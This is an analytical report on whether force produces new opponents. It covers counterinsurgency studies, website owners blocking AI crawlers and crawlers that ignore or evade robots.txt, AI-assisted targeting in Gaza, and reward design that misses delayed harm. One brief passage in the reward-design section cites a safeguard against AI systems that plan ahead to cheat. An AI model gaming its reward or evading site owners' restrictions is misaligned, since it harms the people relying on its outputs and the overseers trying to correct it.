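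Attacks in other places would cause a worse problem. Suppose a shelled village and its match each had ten attacks before the strike, and the shelling then drove angry young men to carry out two extra attacks near the matched village instead of their own. The matched village would have twelve attacks and the shelled village still ten. The shelling would seem to have reduced attacks by a sixth, although it had caused two more.

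Lyall's explanation is partly that villagers who blamed the rebels for provoking the shelling might have pressed them to stop. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechnya differed from Vietnam because the Chechen insurgency was local and decentralised. This may have made it easier to disrupt than a hierarchical organisation like the Viet Cong, which could send help from outside.

### Whether heavier force has the opposite effect

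The effect of force may reverse as force increases, which would reconcile these findings. Eastin and Gade (2018), in *Beheading the Hydra*, found that in Iraq from 2004 to 2009, later attacks first rose and then fell as violence against insurgents increased. They argue that moderate force lets insurgents win support by showing strength and resolve, but that at higher levels insurgents lose too many fighters and civilians become more afraid than angry.

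The political scientist Yuri Zhukov reached a similar conclusion about Chechnya. He found that a government does worst when it uses enough repression to anger people but not enough to stop the rebels from escalating. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, an article about his research, describes monthly data from May 2000 to March 2012, with 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence. Zhukov found the same pattern in data for 71 other countries.

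If this is right, studies that disagree could be correct about different parts of one curve. But armies choose how much force to use, and they may use the most where they already have the troops to hold the ground afterwards, in which case the troops would explain part of the fall in attacks. Very heavy force can also reduce attacks by killing potential recruits or driving them out of the area. Both J and C in the stock equation would then be small because hardly anybody was left to join, and the fall in attacks would not show that force had deterred the survivors.

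### Retaliation without new recruits

Evidence from Syria suggests that attacks can rise quickly without recruitment or a loss of information. *The Bombing of Hospitals and Rebel Responses in Civil War* (Schwab et al., 2025) examines 119 strikes by the Syrian government and its allies, including Russia, on 80 medical facilities in rebel-held parts of north-western Syria between 2017 and 2020. It compares districts in the weeks after a strike with districts that had a similar history but no strike that week.

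One week after a strike, fighting between rebels and government forces killed about 15 more people in the district than it otherwise would have. By the third week the effect was close to zero. Schwab and colleagues argue that this response was too fast to come from recruitment, since new fighters need training. The attacks that rebels clearly started also relied mainly on weapons such as rockets and artillery, which need few extra people. In interviews, doctors, activists and experts said that rebels struck back to show they could protect the population, and that civilians who wanted revenge pressured them to do so.

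This is a problem for the argument Condra and Shapiro used to rule out revenge in Iraq. They argued that insurgents could step up their attacks on demand only if they had been holding back, which seemed unlikely. In Syria some rebels apparently were holding back, since one expert described civilians asking them why they were observing a ceasefire. So a rise in attacks within a week is good evidence against recruitment, but it may come from retaliation by existing fighters as easily as from a loss of information. The case for the information mechanism therefore depends more on the data on tips than on the timing.

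It is less certain that rebels started the extra fighting in Syria. Schwab and colleagues could not tell who started 63% of the clashes, which account for about 10 of the additional deaths. Clashes that rebels definitely started account for only about 2. One interviewee, a former head of the regional health directorate, said that when the government and Russia wanted to enter an area, they first destroyed its hospitals. If so, a strike and the fighting a week later could both have been part of a planned offensive. Schwab and colleagues adjusted for fighting and attacks on civilians in the previous four weeks, but this cannot fully account for what an army was already planning to do.

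### Aid after civilian deaths

If killings lead to attacks because of anger or hardship, help for the victims might weaken the effect. In *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019), Lyall studied an American programme that investigated 1,061 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2013. The programme delivered aid after just over half of the incidents, and he argues that it was assigned almost at random. Attacks on ISAF were on average 23% lower for up to two years where aid arrived. Attacks on Afghan forces and on civilians did not change. Daniel Silverman found in *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020) that American condolence payments in Iraq also reduced insurgent violence.

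These findings suggest that the number of opponents an action creates can change after the action. But they don't show that the people who received help would otherwise have joined the insurgents. Aid could also have reduced attacks by making residents more willing to share information.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

In 2004, the United States began using armed drones against al-Qaeda and Taliban militants in Pakistan's tribal areas, near the Afghan border. Supporters said the strikes killed dangerous people with unusual precision. Critics said they killed civilians and drove their relatives to join the militants.

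*The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, 2016) found that strikes between 2007 and 2011 were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks, and with fewer killings of tribal elders. The main difficulty in concluding that the strikes caused these declines is that the CIA chose when to strike. If it tended to strike when militants were unusually active, attacks might have fallen back to normal afterwards even if the strikes had no effect.

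Rafat Mahmood and Michael Jetter tried to get around this problem in *Gone with the Wind* (2023), which covers 420 drone strikes from 2006 to 2016. Strong wind makes drones harder to fly, so they used wind as an instrument for strikes, much as Dell and Querubin used the rounding of hamlets' scores. They concluded that strikes increased terrorism and caused up to 19% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan during those years.

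This method works only if wind affects attacks solely by grounding drones. Wind could also affect militants directly, by making travel harder or changing how many people are in a market. The method also measures the effect only of strikes that the weather could prevent or delay. An operator who had waited months for a particular commander might have fired in wind that would have grounded other missions, and such a strike would hardly influence the estimate.

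Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied the whole programme instead of individual strikes. In *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), they estimated that it led to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, which had previously had about 21 a month. The strikes did too little damage to explain such a large fall. Mir and Moore attribute much of it to anticipation, since militants who know a drone may be overhead have to be careful about how they communicate and move.

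This could make the two sets of results compatible. Militants face the threat of drones on both calm and windy days, so comparing those days can't show the threat's effect. A programme might suppress attacks for years while each additional strike provoked a few. The results may also differ because they cover different areas. Mahmood and Jetter's total covers all of Pakistan, so it would include attacks by militants who had left the tribal areas for the cities. Their departure would look like a success in an estimate that covered only the area under the drones.

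A rise in attacks after a strike may have causes other than recruitment. In *The Wane of Command* (2021), Anouk Rigterink compared strikes that killed the leader of a militant group with strikes that targeted a leader but missed. In three of the six months after a hit, the group carried out between 48% and 70% more attacks than after a miss. Both kinds of strike can kill civilians and should therefore cause anger, so anger alone would not explain the difference. Rigterink argues that attacks increase because new leaders struggle to control their members.

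For *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?* (2018), Aqil Shah interviewed 167 well-informed adults from North Waziristan, the district that drones hit most often, and found little evidence that strikes had driven local people to join militant groups. Interviews test for recruitment more directly than counts of attacks because they can reveal motives. But people who had joined a group were the least likely to be available for an interview, and their neighbours may not have known why they joined or may have preferred not to say. Shah's result is therefore better evidence against large-scale recruitment than against a small effect.

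### Why the results conflict

Selectivity probably explains part of the disagreement. Condra and Shapiro cite a study of Israeli house demolitions by Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor, who found that suicide attacks fell after the army destroyed the homes of people involved in terrorism, but rose after it destroyed houses because of their location. The army, the population and the type of damage were the same, so the difference plausibly came from whether people could see a connection between the damage and what its victims had done. A precise weapon alone does not make violence selective in this sense. The strikes on Syrian hospitals hit their intended targets, but nothing the patients had done could explain the strikes.

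Selectivity can't explain why attacks fell in Chechnya, where the shelling was indiscriminate. Heavy force may have mattered there, and so may whom people blamed. In the Afghan data, insurgents caused 86% of civilian casualties, but attacks changed only after casualties that ISAF caused. Schwab and colleagues cite evidence from Afghanistan, Iraq and Pakistan that civilians punish foreign forces more than local insurgents for the same kind of harm. The same number of deaths could therefore produce a large C in one place and almost none in another.

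The research designs also detect some mechanisms better than others. Comparing nearby places over a few weeks is a good way to rule out other causes, and it can detect a loss of information or a burst of retaliation. But it is often poor at detecting recruitment, because recruits may take months to appear and may fight somewhere else.

Even in longer studies, the number of attacks would be a poor measure of the number of opponents. Suppose 100 fighters each carry out 0.5 attacks a month, for a total of 50. A strike kills ten of them, including the bomb-maker, and twenty angry relatives join. There are now 110 fighters, but without the bomb-maker each carries out only 0.4 attacks a month, and the total falls to 44. An analyst counting attacks would report that the strike had worked. Now suppose instead that the strike kills ten fighters, including the commander who had restrained the others,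 and nobody joins. The remaining 90 might carry out 0.7 attacks each, raising the total to 63, and the analyst would report backlash.

Johnston and Sarbahi acknowledged that their data could not show whether drone strikes increased recruitment. The Vietnam study came closer than most to measuring recruitment, because its records covered village guerrilla squads as well as attacks.

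## Have AI systems in use produced opposition to themselves?

Since 2023, many website owners have tried to stop AI companies from copying their pages. They often state their objections in public files, so researchers can count these objections far more easily than recruits to an insurgency. The owners' reasons are harder to find out. They may resent what AI companies do, but they may also be following legal advice or hoping for a licence fee. Some owners have never touched the setting because the company that runs their site's software chose it for them.

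The evidence on AI-assisted bombing in Gaza and Iran is much weaker. Speed and the number of targets are easy to measure, but estimates of recruitment are rough and cover a whole war, not just the part in which software played a role.

### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that visits web pages and downloads their content. Search engines have used crawlers since the 1990s to build their indexes. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of crawler that AI companies use. The first type, which includes OpenAI's GPTBot, collects text for training models. The second builds an index for an AI search engine, and the third fetches a page when a chatbot needs it to answer a user's question.

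A site owner can object by putting a text file called robots.txt on the site. The file lists which pages each named crawler may fetch. Two lines, one naming GPTBot and one disallowing every page, are enough to close a whole site to that crawler. The convention dates from 1994 and is voluntary, so it works only if operators program their crawlers to follow the file's rules.

Site owners had a reason to let search engines in, because search results send them visitors. AI crawlers send far fewer. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 figures from Cloudflare, which handles over 16% of the world's internet traffic. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 per visitor and Anthropic's fetched 73,000.

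### How many sites block AI crawlers

Recent estimates of the share of websites that block AI crawlers range from under 1% to 60%, depending on which sites the researchers examined and what they counted as blocking. Liu and colleagues followed 40,455 sites that stayed among the 100,000 most popular from October 2022 to October 2024. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million most visited sites and a separate list of news outlets. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compares reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers the most sites, with a crawl of 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites.

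| Sites | Date | What counts as blocking | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,551 largest sites | To October 2024 | Closing the whole site to at least one AI crawler | 12–14% | Liu and colleagues |
| 37,904 other popular sites | To October 2024 | The same | 8–10% | Liu and colleagues |
| Top thousand sites | August–September 2025 | Closing the whole site to GPTBot | 25.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
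| Top million sites | August–September 2025 | The same | 10.6% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| 3,668 news outlets | 2025 | Disallowing GPTBot | 34.2% | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | Closing the whole site to at least one of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | May 2025 | The same | 9.1% | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues |
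| German sites | October 2026 | Any opt-out from AI training | 0.70% | Lawenda |
| Czech sites | October 2026 | The same | 3.82% | Lawenda |

The two figures for news, 34% and 60%, differ partly because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted only GPTBot and included unreliable outlets. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, they found that 55% disallowed GPTBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found a similar share, 53%, among their reputable sites.

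Blocking spread quickly among those reputable sites. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of them disallowed an AI crawler. By January 2024 half of them did, and the share then climbed slowly to nearly 60%. Among misinformation sites, the share rose from 4.6% to 9.2% over the same twenty months.

Lawenda's percentages are low partly because most websites are small, and small sites rarely block anyone. His lists also leave out many sites that object. The lists come from Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages AI companies use for training, and sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear on them. To measure this bias, Lawenda drew a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains. Of the sites on Common Crawl's list, 2.9% had opted out of AI training, compared with 4.8% of those missing from it. The list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

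### Active blocking and spoiled data

A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, which doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. In October 2024, Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular sites with an ordinary browser, then again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, keeping everything else the same. About 14% of the sites (1,433) refused the visits made under the crawlers' names. Only 35 of these sites also named the two crawlers in robots.txt, so a count of robots.txt rules would have missed almost all of them.

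Active blocking has since become easier. In October 2024, 5.7% of the popular sites using Cloudflare had turned on its option to block AI crawlers. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web*, Cloudflare began blocking them by default in July 2025. Lawenda makes a weaker claim, that Cloudflare asks owners of new domains whether to block them. Blocking has also spread to AI agents, which visit sites to carry out tasks for users. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that one large network now blocks these agents by default on new domains' pages with advertising.

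Some people go further and try to make the data worthless. Glaze, a program for artists, makes small changes to an image so that it is harder for a model to learn the artist's style. Nightshade alters images so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Other tools, including one from Cloudflare, feed crawlers fake pages. Using these tools is closer to insurgency than adding a line to robots.txt, since the aim is to do damage, not just to opt out.

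Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, of whom 83% had acted in response to AI-generated art. Of those, 71% used Glaze. These shares are probably too high for artists in general, because the team found respondents through artists' social circles and professional networks, and one of the researchers, Shawn Shan, helped create Glaze.

### Which crawlers ignore the rules

Liu and colleagues set up two websites whose robots.txt files disallowed AI crawlers, and recorded visits between September 2024 and March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited without prompting from the researchers. Seven of them obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, downloaded the file but ignored it. The ninth, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without checking the file, but obeyed it when the researchers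 prompted a visit.

Crawlers from small operators followed robots.txt much less often. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers that outside developers had connected to ChatGPT. Twenty never requested the file, and only one read and followed it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues tested crawlers on a busy university website in early 2025 (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025). They made the site's robots.txt stricter every two weeks, until it closed the whole site to most crawlers. A crawler that obeys such a ban may still fetch robots.txt itself, so they measured compliance as the share of a crawler's requests that were for that file. Compliance was 100% for GPTBot and ClaudeBot, 20% for the AI search company Perplexity's crawler, 4% for Apple's and 3% for Bytespider.

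Apple's crawler had followed the rules on Liu and colleagues' sites. One possible explanation is impersonation, since any program can call itself Applebot, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some crawlers used other crawlers' names. Some crawlers also hide their own names. According to *terms.txt* (2026), Cloudflare reported in August 2025 that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had disallowed its crawler.

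Even when crawlers follow every rule, site owners may not be able to keep their content out of chatbots' answers. In an early 2026 experiment, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, 2026) built 20 websites about invented people and companies. The sites showed each crawler different details, such as a different home town, so a chatbot's answer revealed which crawler had supplied it. Ten of the 18 chatbots that returned usable answers repeated details that only the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave had seen. The researchers then took half the sites offline and closed the other half to crawlers with robots.txt. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still gave out details from both groups over the next two weeks.

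Search engines had copied the pages before the ban, so this doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules. But it means that if an owner blocks an AI company's own crawler, a search engine's crawler may collect the pages instead. An owner who wants to keep a site out of chatbots may therefore have to give up search engines too, and few businesses can do without them.

### What blocking cost

Publishers that blocked AI crawlers may have lost readers as a result. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, studied 30 large news sites, 24 of which eventually blocked them, mostly in the second half of 2023. Because the sites blocked at different times, the researchers could compare the change in a site's traffic after it blocked with the change over the same weeks at sites that had not blocked yet or never did. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes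 that without the blocking, traffic at both groups would have changed by the same proportion.

Traffic fell by about 7% in the six weeks after a site blocked the crawlers. Some of that drop could have been the loss of the crawlers' own visits, so Zhao and Berman also looked at two sources meant to count only people. The estimates were similar, but their 95% intervals included zero. For the panel of American households' browsing, the interval ran from a loss of about 14% to a gain of about 2%. After about 20 weeks the main estimate was no longer statistically significant either, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

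Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers less often after those publishers blocked AI crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. The timing makes this doubtful. Blocking a training crawler doesn't remove what a model has already learned, and a new model takes months to appear. Chatbots that fetched live pages could have reacted within weeks, but few readers came to news sites through them in 2023. The drop in visits may be real, but its cause is unclear.

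Publishers also changed their pages. Compared with large retailers' sites, news sites added 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the elements that hold articles fell by 31%. Zhao and Berman see this as a move towards content that a language model can't easily reproduce. If they are right, publishers are adapting to language models in a way that counts of blocked crawlers don't measure.

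AI companies may also have lost useful training data. Over 20% of the text collected before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, a training dataset of educational pages, came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu is drawn. The share of text from news outlets rated highly for accuracy fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from strongly partisan outlets grew. They did not find that FineWeb as a whole had become less educational. Blocking may have contributed to the change in news sources, but this comparison can't separate its effect from other changes to the web between 2020 and 2025.

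### Why the sites blocked

The timing suggests that the sites were reacting to AI and not to crawlers in general. Disallow rules against GPTBot multiplied after August 2023, while the share of sites that blocked Google's search crawler stayed at about 4%. But nobody could write a rule against GPTBot until OpenAI published its name, so some of the owners who added one that autumn may already have objected for years by then.

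The Perplexity case is better evidence that a crawler's behaviour can turn people against it. In June 2024, journalists reported that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt. In July, 26 reputable news sites that had willingly given the crawler access to some of their pages blocked it completely. They changed their minds soon after learning what it was doing, which is close to what this report calls recruitment. If a few companies own most of these sites, however, there were far fewer than 26 separate decisions.

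Artists who wanted to block crawlers said most often that they wished to protect their work, had not agreed to its use and had not been paid. Their behaviour partly supports this. Squarespace, a website host, lets customers disallow AI crawlers with one click, and 17% of the artists on Squarespace in Liu and colleagues' sample had done so. Lawenda found the setting in use on only 0.2% of Squarespace sites in his five countries. The samples differ in date and place, but a gap this large suggests that people whose living is at stake are much more likely to object. Settings are still a poor measure of opinion, since 75% of the artists who had not known about robots.txt said, after reading an explanation, that they would probably use it.

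For many publishers, blocking seems to have been a bargaining position. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites in Liu and colleagues' study removed their rules against GPTBot, and many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others. When a publisher's opposition ends once it is paid, it is a form of adaptation, because the publisher wanted a better deal and did not want the AI company to fail.

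The law gives site owners another reason to block crawlers, whether or not a crawler has caused them problems. In the European Union, anyone may copy lawfully accessible pages for data mining unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable form. Chang and He (2025), in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt*, argue that ignoring a robots.txt file can also have legal consequences. Liu and colleagues saw a second rise in disallow rules after August 2024, when the EU's AI Act came into force. They report this only as a correlation, and publishers' lawyers could have recommended adding such rules at any time.

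Lost traffic is a less convincing explanation for the first wave of blocking. Zhao and Berman tested whether a fall in a publisher's traffic made it more likely to block the following week, and found no relation in any of their three sources. Most of the publishers had also blocked before May 2024, when Google began to put AI-written summaries above its search results. But traffic had been falling slowly since early 2023, and this week-by-week test would miss a publisher that blocked after months of decline or because it feared further losses.

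Default settings are the only cause of opt-outs whose share has been measured. In August or September 2026, Shoptet, which provides software for online shops, added a line refusing AI training to its customers' robots.txt files. The line stays unless the shop's owner changes the setting. Lawenda found it on about 60% of Czech shops that use Shoptet, and it accounts for 78% of all Czech opt-outs. Without it, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. The national total alone would suggest that opposition to AI multiplied within weeks, although hardly any shop owners had made a decision.

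Across the five countries, defaults set by such companies account for 15% to 78% of opt-outs. The remaining opt-outs are not all personal decisions either, since many owners copy a ready-made file or use a program that writes one. Defaults matter much less for the large news sites, which usually manage their own files. The evidence that AI companies turned neutral parties into opponents is therefore strongest for news publishers and artists, and weak for the millions of small sites that make up most of the web.

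### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

During the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, the Israeli army used software to help it choose what to bomb. In a statement that November, it said one system, Habsora ("the Gospel"), let it produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, had told the news site Ynet earlier that year that the army used to find 50 targets a year in Gaza and found 100 a day with the new system. Both descriptions measure performance by the speed and number of targets, and neither covers what survivors of the strikes did afterwards.

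In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that a second system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten, which would mean about 3,700 of those people were not militants. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

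In January 2025, Antony Blinken, then the US Secretary of State, said the US estimated that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters in Gaza as it had lost. Reuters put the number at 10,000 to 15,000, citing congressional sources briefed on US intelligence.

In the stock equation, Blinken's statement means that J + C was slightly smaller than X. The recruits the war created, C, were at most all of the recruits, so on these figures the war had removed more fighters than it had created by that date. That would not be backlash in the strict sense, though Hamas was still nearly as large as before. The conclusion depends on the count of losses, which would be too high if it included civilians. The conclusion also leaves out people who joined other groups or who will join when they are older.

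Blinken's estimate covers the whole war, so it can't show what the software contributed. AI could increase recruitment by allowing an army to bomb more places, or by directing strikes at the wrong people. It could also reduce recruitment if it made strikes more accurate, since earlier research suggests that people react differently to violence when they can see why its victims were targeted. Comparing Gaza with a war fought without such software would not isolate the software's effect, because too much else would differ. A convincing study would need something like the rounding of hamlet scores in Vietnam, such as a cut-off in a system's ratings that decided which of two similar buildings the army hit. It would also need local records of who joined an armed group afterwards.

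Any opposition caused by AI-assisted strikes in the 2026 war in Iran would also be hard to measure. Iran conscripts many of its soldiers whatever they think of the enemy, so the size of its forces would be a poor guide to how many people the strikes had turned into opponents. The number of volunteers would be more informative, but a researcher would still have to separate anger at the strikes from anger at the war as a whole.

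## Why can the reward signal miss the opposition?

Nobody knows how many people the air strikes in Gaza or Iran turned into opponents, so an engineer who trains a targeting program has to reward it for something else. Missing counts are one of five reasons a reward can leave out the opposition a policy creates. The new opponents may appear too late to affect training, or in a place the reward doesn't cover. The training data may come from before anyone reacted. Or the designer may have rewarded the policy for removing opponents rather than for having few of them. Each problem needs its own remedy, and better counting solves only the first.

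### Opponents who arrive too late

Take an invented example. A raid removes 20 opponents at once. Five periods later, 30 people join the opposition because of it, and both changes last. The reward in each period is minus the number of opponents. Compared with doing nothing, the raid therefore gains 20 points in every period from the start and loses 30 points in every period from period 5 onwards, counting the period of the raid as 0. A gain of one point in every period for ever is worth 1/(1 − γ), and the same gain starting five periods later is worth γ⁵ times as much. So

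value of the raid = (20 − 30γ⁵)/(1 − γ)

This is positive when γ is below about 0.922 and negative when it is above. At 0.90 the raid is worth about +23, and at 0.95 about −64. Two engineers who agreed on the facts and the reward but chose different values of γ could train opposite policies. Setting γ to 0, which *MONA* (2025) proposes as a safeguard against systems that plan ahead to cheat, would leave the recruits out of the calculation completely.

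Engineers also usually divide training into episodes and restart the simulation after each one. In an episode of fewer than five periods, the recruits never appear, so the raid looks good at any γ. Without discounting, the raid gains 100 points before the recruits arrive and then loses a net 10 points a period, so its total becomes negative only if the episode lasts more than 15 periods. With γ at 0.95, the episode has to last at least 23 periods.

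Short command tours can have the same effect as short episodes. *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017) reports that American officers in Vietnam generally held a field command for six or twelve months. If each period in the example lasts two months, an officer on a six-month tour leaves before the first recruit appears, and one on a twelve-month tour still finishes 90 points ahead.

The obvious remedy is a longer episode and a higher γ. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) also suggests maximizing the long-term average reward without discounting. Under that objective, the raid loses 10 points per period.

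But a long horizon makes learning harder. By the time the 30 recruits appear, the policy has taken many other actions, and it is hard to tell which one was responsible. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes this difficulty in training language models, where a single score at the end of a long task is used to adjust many decisions, with no indication of which ones mattered. *Completion vs Optimality* (2026) studies problems in which harm accumulates, such as dosing a long-term medicine. It warns that a policy can reach the final period and still do badly because it chose the action with the highest immediate reward at each step, a problem that a longer episode would not fix.

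Engineers often reward an early outcome instead of a later one. *Position* (2026), a paper on chatbots and well-being, says that training uses quicker measures, such as engagement and helpfulness, in place of users' long-term well-being.

A more careful option is to penalize an action immediately for the harm it may cause later. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for Oralytics, an app that sends people messages encouraging them to brush their teeth. Too many messages may annoy users, who then ignore later ones. With only 140 decisions per user and very noisy results, the team expected too little data to learn such long-term effects. They used a contextual bandit, a simple learner that considers only the immediate reward. They reduced the reward for sending a message if the user had received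 messages at more than roughly 80% of recent opportunities, or more than 50% if the user was already brushing well. The team used this penalty only for learning and still judged the algorithm by brushing quality alone.

In the raid example, a penalty of more than 20 points would stop even a learner with γ = 0 from choosing the raid. But the designer would already have to know about the recruits to set that penalty.

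### Data from before anyone reacted

Trella and colleagues had two earlier sets of brushing data, from 32 and 13 people, none of whom had received messages. The data therefore contained no evidence of annoyance at messages, and more data of the same kind would not have helped. Experts had to choose the penalty's thresholds from their own knowledge, and the team tuned the penalty's size in a simulation.

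The remedy is to collect data while the policy is running. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of the app with 79 participants from September 2023 to July 2024. The algorithm partly randomized its messages, so the data could show how people responded to them. But it used the same reward design for everyone, so there was no group without the penalty to compare against.

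Annoying a few dozen volunteers with messages about their teeth does little damage, but collecting data on raids means carrying some out, so a designer would want to start with a few of the mildest ones. The designer would also have to wait for later effects, because anyone who stopped a trial of the invented raid after four periods would count 20 fewer opponents and conclude that more raids were a good idea.

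### Counting the opponents who remain

A reward based on the stock of opponents depends on an estimate of that stock, and American estimates in Vietnam were poor. *The War in Numbers* (2024), a chapter in a history of the war, reports that the figure for guerrillas and militia stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967 because hardly anyone was studying it. By the summer of 1967, analysts' estimates of total enemy strength were heading well above 400,000, while the figure released to the press was 297,000.

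General Westmoreland and his deputy worried about how the media would react to an increase in the count of enemy forces, and suggested leaving out the militia. The October report dropped both the militia and the Viet Cong's political staff. The total fell from 295,840 to 235,852, even though the figures for guerrillas and support troops rose. A policy rewarded for keeping the number of opponents low would have been credited with a drop of about 60,000 because of this change in definition. A designer can reduce this risk by fixing the definition in advance and giving the counting to people whose careers don't depend on the result.

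Even a perfect count of opponents would not correct the value of the raid. For the first five periods, it would correctly show 20 fewer opponents, because the 30 recruits are not opponents yet. If γ is 0.90, the learner will still prefer the raid even if it sees a perfect count in every period forever. Measuring current opponents more accurately doesn't show how an action will affect their number later, or make the learner give that effect more weight.

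### Harm in another place

In May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and video of the killing spread across the world. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency calls to the police with gunshots detected by microphones in 13 American cities. Calls per gunshot fell by more than half after the murder and stayed low for the rest of the year. The fall appeared in nearly all the cities, including some that were thousands of kilometres from Minneapolis.

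If each city rewarded its police for local cooperation, the San Diego police would lose points for what an officer did in Minneapolis, while the Minneapolis police would lose points for only a small part of the damage. A reward covering all 13 cities would include the harm, but one department's everyday conduct would hardly affect that reward, so the department would learn little from it. For rare acts with wide effects, a fixed penalty for each act, like the one on messages in Oralytics, may work better.

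Harm can also disappear from the data because the people affected leave. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory content attracts users with extreme views and drives away moderate ones. If the remaining users' clicks are easier to predict, a recommender scored on its predictions will seem to have improved. To measure the harm, the designer would have to follow up with the people who left.

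### Rewarding removals

Now suppose the designer of the raid policy changes the reward to the number of opponents removed. The 30 recruits then add to future reward instead of reducing it, because later raids can remove them. If later raids remove all 30 as soon as they appear and recruit nobody, the first raid leads to a total reward of 20 + 30γ⁵.

| γ | Value when reward is minus the stock | Value when reward is the number removed |
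|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +38 | +21 |
| 0.90 | +23 | +38 |
| 0.95 | −64 | +43 |
| 0.99 | −853 | +49 |

A longer horizon corrects the first reward but makes the second one worse. If the later raids also recruit three people for every two they remove, the value under the second reward rises to 175 at γ = 0.90. Above about γ = 0.922, it grows without limit, at least until the supply of neutral people runs out. This is also the threshold above which a learner would reject the raid under the first reward, because both results depend on whether 30γ⁵ is larger than 20.

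A simple fix, in principle, is to set the reward to removals minus new opponents. The raid is then worth 20 − 30γ⁵, which has the same sign as its value under the stock reward. But this requires a count of new opponents, which organisations seldom have.

### The body count

The best-known reward for removals is the American body count in Vietnam, which commanders used to track progress towards the crossover point. According to *The War in Numbers*, officers who did not report high counts hurt their chances of promotion. Some officers included civilians, and others invented figures. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, recalled superiors telling him to make up a number. A veteran quoted in The New Republic's *The Vietnamization of Afghanistan* said, "We might count the same guy five times."

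Askonas, drawing on the historian Gregory Daddis, disputes the common conclusion that the count failed because it was inaccurate. He argues that the national total was probably wrong by no more than 15 or 20%, partly because artillery and bombing, where the assessments were more cautious, accounted for the largest share of the counted deaths. *The War in Numbers* also suggests that the total may have been about right, but because the invented deaths roughly balanced real ones that nobody could count. Neither view is certain, since Vietnam's own figure of 1.1 million dead seems to be a rough estimate.

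If the total was about right, the Americans knew X in the stock equation fairly well and were still wrong about the war. Askonas says their real mistake was to underestimate how many losses the enemy would accept and how far it could limit those losses by avoiding battle. A more accurate body count would not have corrected either error, nor would it have measured C, the number of people who joined because of American operations. Counting civilians as enemy dead was especially harmful because killings that may have raised C were recorded as progress.

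Headquarters collected many measures besides the body count. DocsTeach's *MACV Directive 88* describes an order listing 110 measures of progress, and Askonas says headquarters received more than 180. But the body count was the only one that an officer in the field could reliably raise during a short tour. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but found only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Officials trying to win over the same population complained that the operation had undone years of their work, but the division's commander was later promoted.

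From about 2003 to 2008, the Colombian government and army gave soldiers cash, holidays and promotions for killing guerrillas. *The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020) found a sharp rise in the number of civilians whom soldiers killed and then passed off as guerrillas. The United Nations estimated as many as 5,000 such killings. Deaths of real guerrillas fell over the same period, partly because the guerrillas withdrew to more remote areas.

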